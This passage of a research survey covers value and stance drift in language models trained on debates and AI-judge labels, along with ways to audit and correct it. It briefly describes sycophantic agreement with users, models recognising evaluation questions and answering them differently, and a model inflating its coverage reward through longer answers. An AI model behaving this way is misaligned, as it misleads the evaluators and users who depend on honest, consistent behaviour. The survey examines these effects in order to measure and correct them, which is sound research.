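The format of a question can make a change in a model's manner look like a change in its values. Li and colleagues suggest that the models in their study agreed with stereotypes more often because they had become more inclined to agree with users in general. Asking about each statement and its negation, as Brockers and colleagues did, would help test this explanation.

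A change in how often a model refuses can also look like a change in its values. *Where do LLM values come from* scores 265 values across 43,960 user requests, and for some values the highest-scoring answer is usually a refusal. A model that refuses less then scores lower on all of those values. When the researchers rebuilt the test around requests that a model would answer, the values still tended to change together, though less strongly. Reporting refusals separately from neutral answers would make a change in refusal rate easier to recognise.

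The stance classifier's errors cancel only if they stay the same between checkpoints. Suppose a model supports immigration in exactly half its answers throughout training. At first, half of those supportive answers are hedged, and the classifier labels a fifth of the hedged ones neutral, so measured support is 45%. If training removes the hedging, measured support rises to 50%, a false drift of five points. People should therefore check a sample of labels from each checkpoint. A single check of 100 labels, as in Bhatia and colleagues' study, can't show whether the classifier's error rate changes during training.

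A classifier may also interpret answers the same way the trained model does. In Revel and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs it ranked wrongly both times. Some of the human labels may have been mistakes, but two models can still agree with each other against people, so a second AI classifier is only a partial check.

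Models may recognise test questions. Bhalla and colleagues found that after DPO, their model was better at identifying questions from well-known evaluation datasets. If a model answered familiar questions more carefully, a published survey would show a drift toward neutrality that users would not see. Adding unpublished questions at every checkpoint would reveal this, because only the answers to the published questions would change.

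Testing many topics produces false alarms. If none of 11 topics has changed and the tests are independent, there is a 43% chance ($1 - 0.95^{11}$) that at least one crosses the 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which Revel and colleagues apply to their features, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% then takes about 2,700 independent answers per topic. Bhalla and colleagues use a looser check, keeping only effects that point the same way in two halves of the data. Pure noise passes that check half the time. Choosing a few topics before training, and treating the rest as leads to follow up in new runs, takes fewer answers than applying a strict correction to every topic.

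### Do survey stances predict conversation?

Even an accurate survey may be a poor guide to how a model treats its users. In the comparison by Huang, Qin and colleagues described in the opening section, questionnaire answers accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' advice. The share was about a sixth for people, so the questionnaires themselves probably account for some of the mismatch between answers and advice.

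That comparison looked at finished models, but an audit needs to know whether a model's behavior changes when its survey answers do. The evidence is mixed. The stances that Dierking and colleagues trained with multiple-choice questions in 2026 also appeared in free-form answers, but Kundu and colleagues' 2023 models seemed to oppose immigration in their yes-or-no answers and not in their full answers. A large shift in a survey may therefore carry over to other formats, while a small one could come from the format itself.

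Bhatia and colleagues adapted their questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written, so they are closer to real use than a questionnaire. But each is a single direct question about a contested topic, and most users don't ask a model for its opinion. A developer could also test each checkpoint on ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter to a newspaper about a planned asylum hostel, and record which arguments the model includes unprompted. If support in the survey rose by five points but the letters stayed the same, the drift might affect only users who ask for an opinion. An audit based on the survey alone would miss drift that appeared only in the letters.

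## Ways to prevent or correct drift

To prevent or correct drift, a developer can change how the models discuss a question, how the judge labels their answers, or how training uses the labels. Researchers have tested remedies at each stage, though mostly on questions with correct answers. None of the experiments below trained a model on debates about contested questions and then checked whether a remedy reduced the drift.

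### Changing the discussion

Each copy should write its first answer before it sees the others', but copies that lean the same way will still mostly agree. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* draws a larger pool of answers and starts the debate from the most varied subset. If each copy says "no" to stopping immigration 90% of the time, three independent answers will include a "yes" in 27% of debates, while the three most varied answers out of ten will include one in 65%. This requires generating seven extra answers per debate.

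Adding debates to the training data could backfire if a majority vote supplies the labels. In most of the added debates, two copies of the model would answer "no" and one would answer "yes", so the vote would produce extra pairs in which "no" beats "yes". That is the kind of data most likely to cause drift.

Debate can also erase initial differences between copies of a model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a higher sampling temperature made copies of Qwen2.5 7B disagree more at first, but by the third round consensus reached 87.2% on hard knowledge questions, close to the 90.1% at the lower temperature. On hard mathematics problems, copies that corrected their own answers in isolation scored 60.7%, compared with 59.3% for debate. Developers might therefore lose little accuracy by replacing debate with isolated self-correction, which would also avoid any drift that debate adds.

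Okawa's experiments suggested that different base models can restrain each other if they don't all lean the same way. But Qian found that mixing model families changed what debaters wrote but not what they chose. Qian suggests giving debaters different information instead, but didn't test this. For example, one copy might get figures on rents and another on hospital vacancies. The developer would then choose the facts, which could introduce a new bias.

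A developer can balance the starting positions by assigning equal numbers of copies of the model to each side and running every question in both wordings and both speaking orders. This takes four times as many debates and cancels much of the effect of wording and order, but it doesn't stop the copies from moving toward a default opinion.

Some methods try to stop dissenters from giving in. The prompt in *Free-MAD* (2025) warns agents that others may be malicious and forbids them to adopt an answer because the majority holds it. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) regulates the relationships between debaters during the debate. With Qwen3-8B, the share of correct minority agents that gave in to a wrong majority fell from 43.3% to 12.5% on grade-school mathematics, and from 41.7% to 18.3% on questions about common misconceptions. Wrong minorities also became more likely to accept a correct majority.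 A debate about immigration, however, has no correct side to protect. Even on factual questions, existing methods can't distinguish debates that expose errors from those that suppress a correct minority, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026).

A simpler remedy is to keep the dissent in the training data by storing the first answers and any final objections next to the agreed text. This makes the examples longer, but the model learns to report disagreement as well as conclusions.

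### Changing the labels

Swapping the order of the answers removes most of the benefit of being listed first. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has its judge compare every pair of websites twice, with their positions swapped, and averages the accuracy of the two passes. This doubles the number of comparisons and does not correct a judge's preference for one side's conclusion.

Adding judges helps little when their errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Kohli found that the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel of nine, and that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. For value questions, choosing judges whose measured leanings differ would make more sense than choosing them by brand.

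Stance-matched pairs address the conclusion directly. The developer compares supportive answers only with other supportive answers, and opposing ones only with opposing ones. In the earlier model of a reward, $r = a\,s + b\,q$, where $s$ is the stance and $q$ the quality, the difference between two matched answers is

$$r_1 - r_2 = b\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

When labelers compare two answers that take the same side, the effect of stance cancels, so the labels contain no direct evidence that one side is better. If every answer takes one of two sides, any three answers include such a pair, so the method requires one extra answer per question and a stance classifier. But if 70% of answers are supportive, about 78% of the pairs will consist of supportive answers. Training that imitates the chosen answers would then also need equal numbers from each side.

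The best evidence for matching the stances of chosen and rejected answers is indirect. Bhatia and colleagues saw small shifts when the two answers mostly shared a stance, and very large ones under DPO when they didn't. Values could still drift with matched answers, because a reward model can inherit a bias from the pretrained model it is built on, or learn to give higher scores to a style that one side uses more. Matching also prevents the developer from teaching an intended preference, such as one for neutral answers over partisan ones.

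A developer might prefer to keep the mixed pairs and subtract the judge's bias afterwards. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone don't allow this, because the verdicts would be the same whether the judge prefers supportive answers or those answers are better. In their tests on a preference for elaborate answers, 26 times as many comparisons didn't help, but presenting the same content in a terse and an elaborate version did, because the style changed while the quality stayed fixed. An answer about immigration can't change sides and keep its content, so the developer needs some labels from a trusted source to correct a bias about stance.

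### Statistical correction with human labels

Xia and colleagues use a small set of human labels to estimate the AI judge's error and then remove it from the large set of AI labels. They call the DPO version debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO). It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\pi;\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\left[\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\ell(\pi;Z_i)\right]$$

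Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair for the model $\pi$, $\hat Z_i$ is the judge's label and $Z_i$ is the human's label. The AI set has $N$ pairs and the human set has $n$ pairs, which the judge also labels. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for differences in how the two sets of answers were written. The bracket is zero when the judge and the human agree; otherwise, it subtracts the loss for the judge's label and adds the loss for the human's.

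The DPO loss is linear in the label, so the correction works like one applied to a simple percentage. Suppose the judge picks the supportive answer in 60% of 9,000 pairs about immigration. On another 1,000 pairs from the same source, the judge picks it 600 times and people pick it 500 times. The estimated bias is 10 points, and the corrected share is

$$60\% - (60\% - 50\%) = 50\%$$

Simple mixing gave 59% in the opening section.

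The corrected figure is less precise than one based on 10,000 human labels would be. If people and the judge disagree on 200 of the shared pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points, only slightly below the 3.1 points from the human labels alone. In that case, the 9,000 AI labels improve precision only as much as about 150 extra human labels would. With 120 disagreements, they would improve it as much as about 830 extra human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

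Training can enlarge any remaining error. If the corrected share is 1.5 points too high, about one standard error, an evenly split model trained to the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would support immigration 65% of the time. That is still far better than the 98% the uncorrected labels would produce. The people also need to label enough pairs on each topic, because with only 20 shared pairs about immigration, the margin of error would be about 19 points.

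Xia and colleagues prove that the reward lost relative to the ideal model is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w-w\rVert\right)$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the model is, $\nu$ is the rate at which judge and humans disagree, and $\lVert \hat w - w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the trained model can represent the ideal one. It also requires enough overlap between the two sets of answers, which $\epsilon$ measures. If people label only polite answers, their labels can't correct the judge on rude ones. Above all, the method treats the human labels as the truth.

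To test DDPO, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in standard datasets, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the last test, a small model acted as the judge and a larger one stood in for people. The table shows win rates against a fixed comparison answer. Opponents and scorers differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all true labels |
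|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The gains are large, but random flips imitate a value bias poorly. They favour neither side and pull every preference toward an even split, so an answer people choose 80% of the time wins 56% of the labels. The small judge is more realistic, although no human labelled those pairs. The researchers didn't compare DDPO with training on the true labels alone, so the results don't show how much the AI labels added.

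The second method, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers, without relying on the Bradley–Terry assumption. On summaries, it scored 71.7%, compared with 66.2% for its counterpart without the correction, but an existing offline method that also lacked the correction scored 73.1%.

Another option is to replace the judge's labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labels pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In a small human evaluation, models trained on the probe's labels with identity preference optimization (the method DIPO builds on) beat models trained on 50,000 original labels, while those trained on the same probe labels with DPO did worse than that baseline.

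### Changing the training

A larger $\beta$ limits how far any bias can move the model, but it also weakens useful learning. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a larger $\beta$ made hidden traits transfer more strongly.

When training runs over repeated rounds, the developer can penalize the model for diverging from the original model instead of the latest one. If the judge doesn't change, the optimum then stays the same from round to round, but the penalty also limits legitimate improvement. Adding fresh human data in every round also limits drift, but human labels cost far more than AI labels.

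The developer can also decide before training which topics to audit and how far the model's stances on them may shift, then audit each checkpoint and keep the last one within those limits. This suits preference optimization better than SFT, because during SFT stances can shift before the model has finished learning to follow instructions. Since Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets most of a model's stances, balancing the stances in the SFT data may do more to limit drift than any later adjustment.

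### Preserving a range of views

The remedies so far try to keep a model's stances in place, while pluralistic methods try to preserve many views at once. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of defensible views in its answer. A steerable model faithfully represents a particular perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as a specified population does.

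Slocum and colleagues pursue the distributional aim by splitting the KL penalty in two. One part, with strength $\alpha$, rewards variety, and the other, with strength $\beta$, keeps the model near its starting point. The optimum becomes

$$\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi(O)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(O)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the share of labels that favour support. With $p = 0.6$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an evenly split model ends at 60% support, compared with 98% under ordinary DPO. This stops training from exaggerating a majority, but if the 60% came from a biased judge, the model would faithfully reproduce the bias.

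In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train models on many answers to the same task, such as one person's replies to a survey, so that the models learn to predict a spread of answers. They found that ordinary instruction tuning had significantly lowered models' accuracy at adapting to such data in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On new multiple-choice tasks, models trained with their method did better than the pretrained models on a measure of probability in 14 of 15 comparisons, though accuracy mostly stayed the same. The method doesn't train models to chat, so it can't simply replace instruction tuning.

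*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains for Overton pluralism by rewarding answers that cover a reference list of viewpoints without repetition. Qwen3-8B's coverage score rose from 21.0 to 47.2, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when explicitly asked for several views. Without the reward for distinct viewpoints, the model tested inflated its coverage by writing increasingly long answers. A model wrote the reference viewpoints and people reviewed them. An answer would earn nothing for including a view missing from that list.

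A model that presents many views once may not keep presenting them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues for also testing whether disagreement stays visible after a user pushes back. Covering many views can also conflict with political neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that the two are moderately negatively correlated.

### Correct according to whom?

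Removing a bias requires a reference position to measure it against, and critics argue that no neutral one exists. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that even taking no position favours the stronger side. Statistical correction has this problem because its result depends on the human labels used as the reference. If the 1,000 human labels in the example had favoured support 65% of the time, the judge's 60% would have counted as a bias *against* immigration, and the correction would have raised the judge's figure. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target, not as ground truth.

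Anchoring a model to an earlier version can preserve a political lean that was already in its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that political stances leaned the same way in all the pretraining and post-training datasets it studied.

One reply is that neutrality can be a matter of degree. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces this view to the philosopher Joseph Raz. It also notes that John Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible but distinguished it from neutrality of procedure and of aim. Some corrections need very little agreement about values. For example, people on both sides of the immigration debate can accept that an answer shouldn't win just because it came first.

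For other corrections, the developer can declare a target that specifies whose views it represents, on which questions, and with what uncertainty. This lets others object to the target and makes unintended drift measurable, though it doesn't make the target neutral. For example, the target might be to match a national survey or to stay within three points of the model's starting position, and the same final model could meet one and miss the other.

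Public input can help choose the target. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins the highest approval it can from opposing sides while keeping their approval equal. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 with the more conservative side and 0.72 with the more liberal one. Answers with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 and 0.69, respectively. People who disagree about an issue such as immigration can therefore often agree on what makes a good answer.

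This is the most practical reply to the objection, though the researchers still had to choose the issues, the country and the definition of each side. Equal approval also gives a small group as much weight as a large one, though the researchers note that the groups could be weighted differently. Approval is a poor guide on factual questions, which the researchers deliberately left out.

### Which remedies lower answer quality?

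A remedy for drift can improve quality when it removes errors. The method in *Group Perspective Matters* raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 76.3% to 85.0%, and DDPO improved results on every task in the table. Matching the chosen and rejected answers for stance may reduce quality only slightly, because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than how much better they were than the rejected ones.

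Correcting a judge for a bias it doesn't have can make it less accurate. Xu and colleagues adjusted for a preference for elaborate answers, assuming that elaboration was unrelated to quality. The adjustment raised the share of the best answers identified by five cheap, biased judges by 20–32 percentage points, but lowered it from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias. They suggest using at least ten trusted labels to check whether a correction helps before applying it.

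Preserving variety can also lower quality. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a moderate $\alpha$, below the level that gives proportional representation, and quality declined at high values. Fu and colleagues found that weighting distinctness as heavily as coverage reduced a smaller model's coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference viewpoints.

Readers approve of balanced answers somewhat less than answers that take their side. The average loss of approval in Stray and colleagues' study was under 10%, but it reached 26% among conservatives on abortion, and some participants objected to any mention of the other side. A developer could limit this loss by asking for balanced answers only on contested questions and leaving mathematics and programming data unchanged.
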